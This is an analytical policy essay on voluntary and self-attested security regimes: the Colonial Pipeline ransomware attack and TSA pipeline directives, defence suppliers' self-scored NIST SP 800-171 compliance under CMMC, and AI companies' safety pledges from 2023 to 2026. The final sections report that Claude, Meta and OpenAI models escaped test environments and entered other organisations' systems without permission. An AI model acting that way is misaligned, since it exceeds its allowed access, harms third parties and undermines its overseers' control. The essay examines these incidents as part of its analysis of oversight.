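Colonial Pipeline runs a 5,500-mile system that moves about 100 million gallons of fuel a day. It had taken part in TSA's voluntary corporate and facility reviews in earlier years. TSA invited it to undergo the new architecture review in 2020, but the review had not happened by the time of the attack.

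Accounts differ on why Colonial had not agreed to the cyber review before the attack. Bonnie Watson Coleman, who chaired one of the two subcommittees at a June 2021 hearing, said TSA had asked the company at least 13 times to take part in physical and cyber assessments. Colonial had repeatedly put them off, citing COVID-19, and had left some emails unanswered, according to her statement in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021). It agreed to the cyber review three weeks after the attack. TSA's witness, Sonya Proctor, described the exchange more mildly, as a conversation that had gone on "over a period of time".

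Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, denied that the company had refused a review. At a hearing the week before, he blamed the delay on the pandemic and a move to new offices, and called it "a timing issue" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). That may be honest, but it also shows that TSA's earlier claim that nobody had declined a review meant little, since a company could avoid a review by repeatedly postponing it.

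Blount's testimony also suggests why a company in this position might not hurry. Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had considered how a cyberattack would affect consumers or the economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way," Blount replied. He said the board had never refused money for security and the company had spent over $200 million on IT in five years. He did not say how much of this went to cybersecurity. Senator Josh Hawley pointed out that Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in 2018 alone.

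### How the attackers got in and what the shutdown cost

On April 29, 2021, somebody used an employee's username and password to log in to the virtual private network (VPN) that Colonial's staff used for remote access. Utility Dive reported that this was the earliest sign of the intrusion that Mandiant's investigators found. Colonial normally required multi-factor login for remote access, but the intruder used an old VPN profile that needed only a password and that Colonial had not meant to keep in service. Like Change Healthcare three years later, Colonial had the right control but missed a place where it was needed.

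The attackers took nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours. On May 7 Colonial's staff found a ransom note, and a control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline to shut down. The ransomware had locked the company's business computers. By June, Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the separate systems that control the flow of fuel, but on May 7 nobody knew whether they had. Blount said that even a one percent chance that they had would have justified the shutdown.

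The pipeline stayed closed from Friday until the following Wednesday afternoon. Blount understood that the whole system had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out, according to Hawley. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. The attackers' decryption tool only partly worked, and a month after the attack Colonial was still restoring seven of its finance systems.

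Much of this cost therefore fell on people who had no say in Colonial's security. The case is an unusually clear illustration of Woods and Seymour's argument for government involvement.

### Would the review have helped?

The architecture review might not have prevented the attack. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that it "probably would not have resulted in finding that legacy VPN", because TSA's reviewers used a questionnaire and did not go into the company's systems. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and TSA contradicted him on the format a week later. Proctor wrote in testimony that, besides using a questionnaire, reviewers analyze traffic on selected parts of the network and examine the network diagram.

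TSA is more likely to be right about how its own review works, but Blount may still be right about the VPN. Colonial had hired testers to try to break in, and they had not found the old VPN profile. A network diagram shows the connections a company knows about. An analysis of traffic might well miss a connection that nobody was using, or one outside the parts of the network selected for review.

A reviewer might have asked whether every route into the network required a second factor, which might have prompted somebody to look for exceptions. Okta found exceptions in its own products in much this way when it signed the software pledge. But this is conjecture, as is any assumption that Colonial would have acted on the reviewer's advice, which it would have been free to ignore.

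The review was better suited to finding weaknesses in the systems that run a pipeline, because TSA designed it to test whether those systems are reliable and resilient. Colonial closed its pipeline because it could not be sure those systems were safe. Stronger separation between the business and control networks might have made the shutdown shorter or unnecessary, but this is uncertain because Colonial also needed some of its business systems to restart the pipeline. It ran small sections by hand, but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole system that way.

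The testimony shows only that an important company went without a review the government had offered it, that one way into its network lacked a basic control, and that the company's own tests had not revealed the gap.

### What became compulsory

TSA could respond without a new law. GAO's *Surface Transportation* (2024) explains that the agency can issue security directives without notice or public comment. The first pipeline directive took effect on May 28, 2021, and a second followed in July. Both applied only to operators of critical pipelines, a subset of the more than 3,000 pipeline companies. The table compares the directives' main duties (Proctor; GAO 2021) with what TSA had done before.

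| Subject | Voluntary programme | Directives of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Operators chose whether to follow them | Operators had to compare their practices with the cybersecurity guidelines and report any gaps to TSA |
| Reporting attacks | TSA asked operators to report them | Operators had to report to CISA within 12 hours |
| Contact with TSA | Informal relationships | Each operator had to name a cybersecurity coordinator |
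| Review of network design | By invitation | Every year |
| Protective measures | Recommendations | Specific measures, and a contingency plan for an attack |

Much of the right-hand column came from the voluntary programme. The first directive used the existing guidelines as its standard, and the second required an annual design review of the general kind that Colonial had postponed. TSA had also increased its pipeline security staff from six positions to 34 since October 2019, and some of the staff had trained in cybersecurity. An agency that first had to write a standard and recruit inspectors could hardly have issued an order in three weeks. Counting participants would miss this benefit of the voluntary years.

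GAO noted that the voluntary guidelines also lacked key mitigation strategies, so a company could have carefully checked itself against them and still missed something important.

Because TSA relied on invitations, it could not make sure it reached the companies that mattered most. Many companies did accept, and TSA had completed 23 architecture reviews in 2021 by late May. One postponement does not show that critical companies are generally less willing than others, and Colonial's earlier cooperation suggests that willingness varies with the timing and the request. But when a single company carries nearly half of a region's fuel, high participation among the others does little to protect the region's supply if that company does not take part.

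### From methods to results

Some politicians had doubts about regulation before the second directive appeared. At the Senate hearing, Ron Johnson warned that government standards would often be out of date and that companies would be punished for being victims of crime. He preferred private certification, with insurance priced according to the result. Blount was more receptive, saying regulation "can be healthy" and standards would especially help smaller companies.

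Proctor had told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the second directive would be "rather prescriptive", and that TSA would restrict access to it because of the detail it contained. Operators objected that some of the required methods and deadlines suited office computers better than the equipment that runs a pipeline, where a software change can interrupt the flow of fuel.

In July 2022 TSA reissued the directive so that it specified results, such as being able to keep a pipeline running safely when the office network is compromised, and let each operator propose how to achieve them. This is similar to the NIST framework's approach, except that TSA must approve each operator's plan.

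The change addressed a reasonable complaint, but it made the inspectors' job harder. Judging whether a company's network design would keep fuel moving during an attack takes more expertise than checking whether it has installed a patch by a deadline, and operators had found TSA's expertise lacking in 2018.

### Whether practice changed

There is little evidence on whether the directives made pipelines more secure. Blount said in June 2021 that Colonial already complied fully with the first directive, but that directive required little more than reporting, a named contact and a self-assessment. At the House hearing a week later, Watson Coleman asked whether TSA had the staff and resources to hold operators to account, and Proctor said it did.

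The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general was less confident, concluding that the 2021 directives should strengthen operators' defences if implemented, but that TSA had not ensured that all operators met the requirements on time (DHS OIG, 2023). According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, TSA had no formal system for tracking what operators had done and had not followed up on their assessments of how well their security worked. GAO had found much the same failing in the voluntary programme five years earlier.

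That makes any compliance rate for the first two years hard to trust. It also wasted a possible baseline, the 52 architecture reviews that TSA and CISA expected to complete by the end of September 2021. If TSA had repeated those reviews a year or two later and counted how many of the original weaknesses remained, it would have had direct evidence of changes in practice. It could not have credited every improvement to the directives, because the attack itself must have frightened many operators into action.

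GAO also reported in January 2024 that the directives' requirements did not align with leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted them. Later that year, TSA had still not carried out four of GAO's six cybersecurity recommendations, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* (2024).

The inspector general also recommended that TSA complete a permanent rule, because the directives were temporary and the agency had to keep renewing them. TSA published a proposed rule in November 2024, more than three years after the attack. Unlike a directive, a permanent rule normally goes through public comment, so operators can challenge unworkable requirements before they become binding.

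## US defence suppliers: what checks on self-attestation found

US defence suppliers that handle the defence department's restricted information must meet a federal security standard under their contracts. Although the standard is mandatory, it is relevant to voluntary frameworks because for years suppliers only had to declare that they met it, and hardly anybody checked. Counting adopters would reveal little, since the duty covers all these suppliers, so the question is how reliable unchecked declarations are. Auditors and government assessors found that most of the suppliers they examined fell short of the standard.

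### A fixed list and a single score

The US defence department relies on about 200,000 companies for everything from weapon systems to maintenance, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but is subject to government restrictions. These companies have had to apply the 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171 since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Unlike the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 is a fixed list, so a firm can fail an assessment against it.

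At first, a supplier in effect declared its compliance by signing the contract. In late 2020 the department began asking for a score as well. The rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (Federal Register, 2020), describes three levels of assessment. The supplier does the "Basic" one itself, and government assessors do the "Medium" and "High" ones.

The score starts at 110 and falls by 1, 3 or 5 points for each missing control, depending on its importance (Vivid Technical's *SPRS Score Guide* explains the weights). With very few exceptions, a half-finished control counts as missing. The possible deductions add up to 313, which is why Ancitus, a company that advises suppliers, gives the lowest possible score as −203. Suppose a firm lacks two 5-point controls, one 3-point control and six 1-point controls:

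110 − (2 × 5) − (1 × 3) − (6 × 1) = 91

A firm that lacks nineteen 1-point controls also scores 91, although it may be much safer than the first firm, whose gaps could include having no multi-factor login at all. Under the contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a supplier reports its total score, the date of the assessment and the date by which it expects to reach 110, but not which controls it lacks. The department therefore cannot tell the two firms apart from their reports.

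The 2020 rule required suppliers to report a score but set no minimum, so a supplier could report a low one and remain eligible for contracts. That should have encouraged honesty. But a firm competing for work also had a reason to report a high score, and little reason to expect an on-site check.

### What auditors and assessors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) predates the scores. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the contractor held no controlled information, or it kept the information on government systems. They examined the other nine and found deficiencies at all of them, including missing multi-factor login, weak passwords, unpatched flaws and poor protection of data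 on removable drives.

The auditors checked only nine contractors and did not choose them at random. But if half of all contractors had no deficiencies, the chance that nine picked at random would all have deficiencies would be only about 1 in 500. Full compliance was therefore probably uncommon, unless the auditors chose unusually weak firms.

The audit was almost as critical of the department, whose contracting offices had no process for checking a supplier's network before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved controlled information. In one case, classified information remained on a contractor's commercial cloud service for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly. In May 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed two of the audit's recommendations as open.

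The largest set of checks comes from the department's own assessment centre. Its director, John Ellis, told README, a news site run by a security company, that his staff had assessed 220 contractors over three years (*Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*). Three-quarters had failed to put baseline controls in place and had to sign an agreement to fix the problems. The article gives no details of how the centre chose the contractors, but the centre's early assessments were voluntary, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*. Companies that expect to fail rarely invite an assessor, so the failure rate among all suppliers may have been higher.

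Smaller checks had similar results. CSIS cites a 2022 review in which the inspector general found that all ten research contractors it examined had violated the standard. An analysis published by Inside Cybersecurity (2019), apparently by a private assessor, found no fully compliant company, even among contractors that knew about the duty and wanted to meet it. A firm that sells assessments has a reason to find faults, but the government's assessors found much the same.

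These findings show how many suppliers broke their promise to meet the standard, but not how insecure those suppliers were. A supplier with 108 of the standard's 110 controls still falls short. The checks also cannot show whether the duty to meet the standard improved security, because none of them compared suppliers with similar companies that had no such duty. A company that went from 40 controls to 90 because of its contract would count as a failure in every check.

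Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Department of Defense. The department had not verified which suppliers complied, so it could not tell whether compliant suppliers had fewer incidents.

### Declared scores and verified ones

Measuring how far suppliers overstate their security requires comparing each company's declared score with a verified one. The most direct comparison available is second-hand. Pivot Point Security (2022), a consultancy, relayed findings from Ellis about companies that had applied to become official assessors of other suppliers. Of the applicants that had claimed scores above 100, 70% could not support the claim.

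These companies were offering to assess others against the standard and knew that the government would check them first, so their scores should have been among the most accurate. However, the account doesn't give the number of companies or how far their scores fell, so small drops, such as from 104 to 98, can't be distinguished from large ones.

Many wrong scores are probably honest mistakes. Inside Cybersecurity reported that, in a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, more than four in ten companies had never read the cybersecurity clause, and half of those that had read it struggled to follow it. The inspector general also found that the department had no process for marking controlled information or telling contractors when they received it. A supplier that does not know which of its files the clause covers may leave part of its network out of the assessment.

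Two vendor surveys from August 2026 offer tentative evidence on more recent scores, but neither checked contractors' networks. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that 65% of contractors were confident in their own score, down from 89% a year earlier, although scores had reached a record high. MeriTalk reported that 63% of contractors assessed by an outside party said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all the assessed contractors had paid for help to prepare. If more than a third of these well-prepared companies needed another try, the scores of companies that have never been assessed deserve even less trust.

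According to Inside Defense, the assessment centre once planned to carry out Medium assessments of contractors that had scored themselves, starting with each company's security plan. This would have been a better check than these surveys. If the department did this for a random sample and published both scores for each company, the results would show how often self-assessed scores are wrong and how large the error usually is.

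### When a false score leads to a legal case

The main safeguard against false declarations is the False Claims Act, a civil law that lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false statements to obtain public money. A whistleblower who brings a successful case receives a share of the money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

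One settlement shows how wrong a declared score can be. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, meaning the company lacked controls worth about four-fifths of the possible deductions. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP corrected its score only in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an anonymous commentary on the settlement, argues that the Defense Department had no way to test whether the score matched the company's security when it awarded a contract.

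The Justice Department also sued the Georgia Institute of Technology and its research corporation over a score of 98. It alleged that the score described a "fictitious" campus-wide system rather than any system that handled the controlled information. The research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025. The settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

Both cases began with insiders, so they are a poor guide to how common false scores are. A company with no unhappy employee may never come to the government's attention. Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the department on supply-chain security, told README that the law was a poor tool for enforcing a security standard, partly because whistleblowers have a financial interest. His concern is fair for routine mistakes, but employees were among the few people who could know that a score was false while nobody else was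 inspecting suppliers' networks.

The law may also give a company that is worried about its compliance some reason not to commission a consultant's report. It covers reckless disregard for the truth as well as deliberate lies, but prosecutors have an easier case when the company already has a damning report in its files.

### Outside assessment, planned and then suspended

The department responded to the 2019 audit with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC is mainly meant to verify that suppliers meet existing security requirements, and it adds few new ones for most of them. A supplier needs the right CMMC status to win a contract. The first version had five levels and would have sent an outside assessor to most suppliers. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department reduced it to three levels and let many more companies assess themselves.

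The table combines the department's 2021 estimates of company numbers, which README reports, with GAO's description of the levels and the department's current rules.

| Level | Companies | Requirements | Planned check | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 140,000 | 15 basic ones | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | About 80,000 | The 110 controls | Outside assessment every three years for about half, self-assessment for the rest | Self-assessment every three years, plus government checks of some firms |
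| 3 | About 500 | The 110 controls and 24 more | Outside assessment, then a government one | No Level 3 requirement |

The department planned four phases. Phase I, which required only self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. Phase II would have introduced outside assessments at Level 2 a year later, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and full coverage in 2028.

The programme might not have enough assessors. By December 2025 it had 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors, according to GAO. If 40,000 companies needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 145 a year, or nearly three a week. GAO found that the department had not worked out how to cope with a shortage. Officials could waive the requirement, but GAO warned that frequent waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

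On July 13, 2026, the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended Phase II before it began. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*.

CSIS points out that critics often confuse the cost of an assessment with the cost of the required controls. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2, including preparation and about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration's estimate of up to about $594,000 also includes putting the controls in place, which suppliers with controlled information have had to do since 2017. For those suppliers, a large bill for catching up is evidence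 that their earlier declarations were wrong.

The complaint about cost is more persuasive for firms that do not handle controlled information. Large contractors have demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that may never receive such information, because that is safer than finding out later that they needed it. The cost is new for those firms, and stricter rules on who needs Level 2 would help them without removing outside checks for everyone else.

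When the department asked industry about reform, it received more than 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, so they are weak evidence about whether outside assessment is worth its cost. In late October, a departmental task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

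The law firm Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* stresses that the 110 controls and the False Claims Act remain in force during the suspension. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, suggests that declared scores could become "Exhibit A" in investigations. But with outside assessment on hold, the department again relies mainly on suppliers' self-declarations, an arrangement that failed before.

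### After the assessor leaves

Davies also said that CMMC relied too much on assessing companies at a single point in time. This is a reasonable criticism, since certificates last three years, and the payment card industry provides some evidence for it. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and the largest merchants must pass an assessment every year. Verizon, which sold these assessments, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant when it checked them less than a year after they had passed. Its clients may not have been typical, and one lapsed control was enough to count as a failure. Even so, passing an assessment is evidently better evidence of compliance at the time than later in the year. CMMC requires annual declarations between assessments, but these would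 not reliably catch the decline because they are also self-attestations.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Under CMMC a supplier would choose and pay its assessor, so an assessor known for strictness could lose customers to a lenient one. The body that accredits the assessors had a similar conflict of interest. README reports that some of the companies underwriting it were also going to apply to it for accreditation.

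The department's vetting of assessors also had weaknesses. The law firm Wiley's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* describes an audit that found some assessment organisations had won authorisation without formal assurance that their teams included both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead. These organisations must also pass a government assessment of their own networks' security, but it doesn't test whether they judge their customers honestly.

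Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards, has relied on outside evaluation for much longer. The manufacturer chooses its product's security requirements, and an accredited laboratory, normally paid by the manufacturer, checks the product against them. Certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and used software to match the products to a public database of flaws. They note that researchers have found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels of assurance, including flaws that let an attacker recover secret keys. They also identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe flaws, so what the laboratory has to check seems to matter.

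The study is good evidence that an expensive outside check can miss serious problems, but it cannot show that the laboratories were lenient with their customers. It compares certified products only with one another, and a laboratory with no financial tie to the manufacturer might have missed the same flaws. Some of these flaws are subtle cryptographic mistakes that specialists took years to find.

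In a randomised trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the conflict of interest more directly, using pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

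The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the fee mattered on its own. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than repeating a judgement about a company's network. But the defence department could adopt the same arrangement without paying for the assessments itself. Suppliers would pay fees into a pool, the accreditation body would assign assessors, and the department's own centre would reassess a random sample of the companies that passed.

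## Safety pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Unlike defence suppliers' declarations, the safety promises that the White House sought from AI companies in 2023 were not made under a contract. They also came with no score and no date for reporting back. Companies made further promises in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. Each round was more specific than the last about what a company should produce or who should check it, but the companies have kept a good deal of control over the checking.

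### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concern cybersecurity directly. The companies promised to "red-team" major new models, which means having testers try to get harmful behaviour out of them. The testers were to look at several dangers, including "the ways in which systems can aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. They agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to staff who needed it, and set up a programme to detect insider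 threats.

The promises covered less than they appeared to. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version applied only to models more powerful than every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover any model from a signatory that never surpassed those. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, which is a more sensible test.

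### Scoring the promises

Nobody in government was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues tried to do it from public documents. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text, such as "insider threat detection program". They then searched for material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

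The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Of the eight commitments, securing model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, and Anthropic was the only company that gave any sign of having an insider-threat programme. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers on the White House's list, including cyber capabilities.

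A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, whether or not the company had done the work. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish much, and they had an obvious reason not to describe their weight security in detail, because doing so would help a thief. Some of the eleven companies also had little to protect. Several largely do not develop their own models, and Meta had released the weights of its leading models for anyone to download.

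The companies had promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their systems. The average score on this pledge was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Unpublicized work is a much less plausible explanation for low scores here, because a company with a bounty should want to advertise it to attract reports, so most of the zeros probably reflect real inaction.

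The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, which marks AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, but many earned full marks because they had no products that generate images or sound. The researchers also relied on companies' own statements, so a company could score a point for describing an access-control system that worked badly. In this respect the study resembles a count of self-attestations, although the researchers judged the statements more strictly than most such counts do.

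The judgements were also difficult. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, but they would have agreed on about half by chance, because there were only two possible answers and about half the points were awarded. Wang and colleagues blame the vague wording of the commitments, which seems fair, since it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy". Small differences between companies therefore mean little, although the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to result from inconsistent scoring.

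These scores do not show what the pledge changed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but both had more than 15 months to publish something, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Forum members have the most staff to write safety documents and face the most public attention. The one indicator that all 16 companies met through their own publications was reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway.

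Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and especially what they would not have done otherwise. Companies would have an incentive to overstate how much the commitments changed their behavior, but outsiders would at least have a dated account to check.

### Seoul: a document and a date

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came closer to this. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the companies had also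 committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. The frameworks were due by the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed before then, making 20.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, keeps a list of published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the list had twelve companies, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories, so 60% of signatories had published something. The other eight included IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and said it would finish within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, about six months after the deadline.

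The deadline seems to have mattered. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the week or so before the summit closed. Companies might have written such documents eventually, but the timing is hard to explain without the promise. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of the 2023 commitments, though only of an effect on publication, the easiest part to fulfil.

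Each company chooses which dangers its framework measures, the level at which a danger requires stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. As with the NIST framework, no outside body sets a passing standard, and a company can also rewrite its target when it is close to missing it.

Developers have since revised their frameworks in both directions:

- **Google DeepMind** added recommended levels of protection for model weights in February 2025. In September it added a category for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.
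- **OpenAI** added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to say so publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- **Anthropic** narrowed its security standard for weights in May 2025, days before the standard first applied to one of its models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The same revision introduced regular published reports on the risks of its models.

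Some of these changes are defensible. A promise that binds one developer while its competitors continue may do little for safety, and a security standard that no company can meet will not protect model weights. But the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge was the promise to stop, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both made that promise more conditional. Counting published frameworks would not reveal this change.

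Frequent revision also makes it harder to tell whether a company has kept to its framework, because an outsider has to work out which version applied to a given model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds that are new since the previous report six months earlier. They cover the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

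Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so counts from 2026 no longer measure purely voluntary behaviour. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead sponsors of three such state laws described recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies as a "warning shot".

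### The accord of September 2026

Those cases also prompted the next round of promises. Anthropic had reported four incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. All three companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test for cyber risk.

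The incidents show that a promise to test needs to cover how safely the company runs the tests. They don't establish that the earlier promise failed, because they happened during testing, and a company that never tested its models would have had none to report. Outsiders also know about the incidents because the companies disclosed them.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each agreed to four layers of control, according to the text in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

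1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, and whether they behave as intended. The controls must also ensure that the models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

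Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that broke it. But he added that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation grow louder. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

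More than 30 people sat at the table, and most did not sign. The most notable absentees were Microsoft and Amazon. Both had signed in 2023 and in Seoul, and Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch, as Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports. It would be a mistake to read a refusal to sign as indifference to safety. In a paper published in December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the company called for governments to test the most advanced models before release and to make that testing mandatory, which goes well beyond the accord. (The accord gives the government no role in testing. A separate order of June 2026 deals with that.)

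Industry largely wrote the promise. According to Stan, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Software makers had also bargained over the wording of CISA's pledge, but an agency wrote the first version of that one. A company that drafts its own commitments is likely to choose ones it is fairly sure it can meet.

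*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Four of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had let in an outside assessor for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their own companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Hiring an external evaluator would extend what those four already do, but it may be a bigger change for Nvidia and xAI, so those two are the companies to watch for an effect of the accord.

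### Deadlines for starting

The accord originally set no deadlines. In early December, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The table lists the deadlines from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Part of the accord | Deadline | What the company must have done |
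|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | December 31, 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| Internal controls | January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| Internal team | December 31, 2026 | Formed a team to monitor model safety |
| External auditor | December 31, 2026 | Hired one |
| Board committee | January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting to review compliance |

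The Paris deadline suggests that dates like these can work, and most are easy to check. Outsiders will know within weeks whether each company has named an auditor and published a roadmap.

However, the deadlines cover setting up the checks, not completing them. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and meet its commitment in full without ever receiving a report. The board's deadline is only an aim. Each company sets the internal standards its auditor will measure it against, and these are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A diligent auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards, but the company could also wait and then present standards it already meets.

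The four commitments also do not include publishing the auditor's findings, which go to a committee of the company's own board. Each company chooses its auditor, so the conflict of interest that affected the checks on defence suppliers could arise here too, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

### What an outside review can find

Anthropic's dealings with METR give some idea of how much an external evaluator can add, and how much this depends on the terms of the arrangement. In August 2026 Anthropic published its report on the risks from its own models. It argued that misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that its tests would probably have detected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its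 safeguards would probably stop several kinds of harm.

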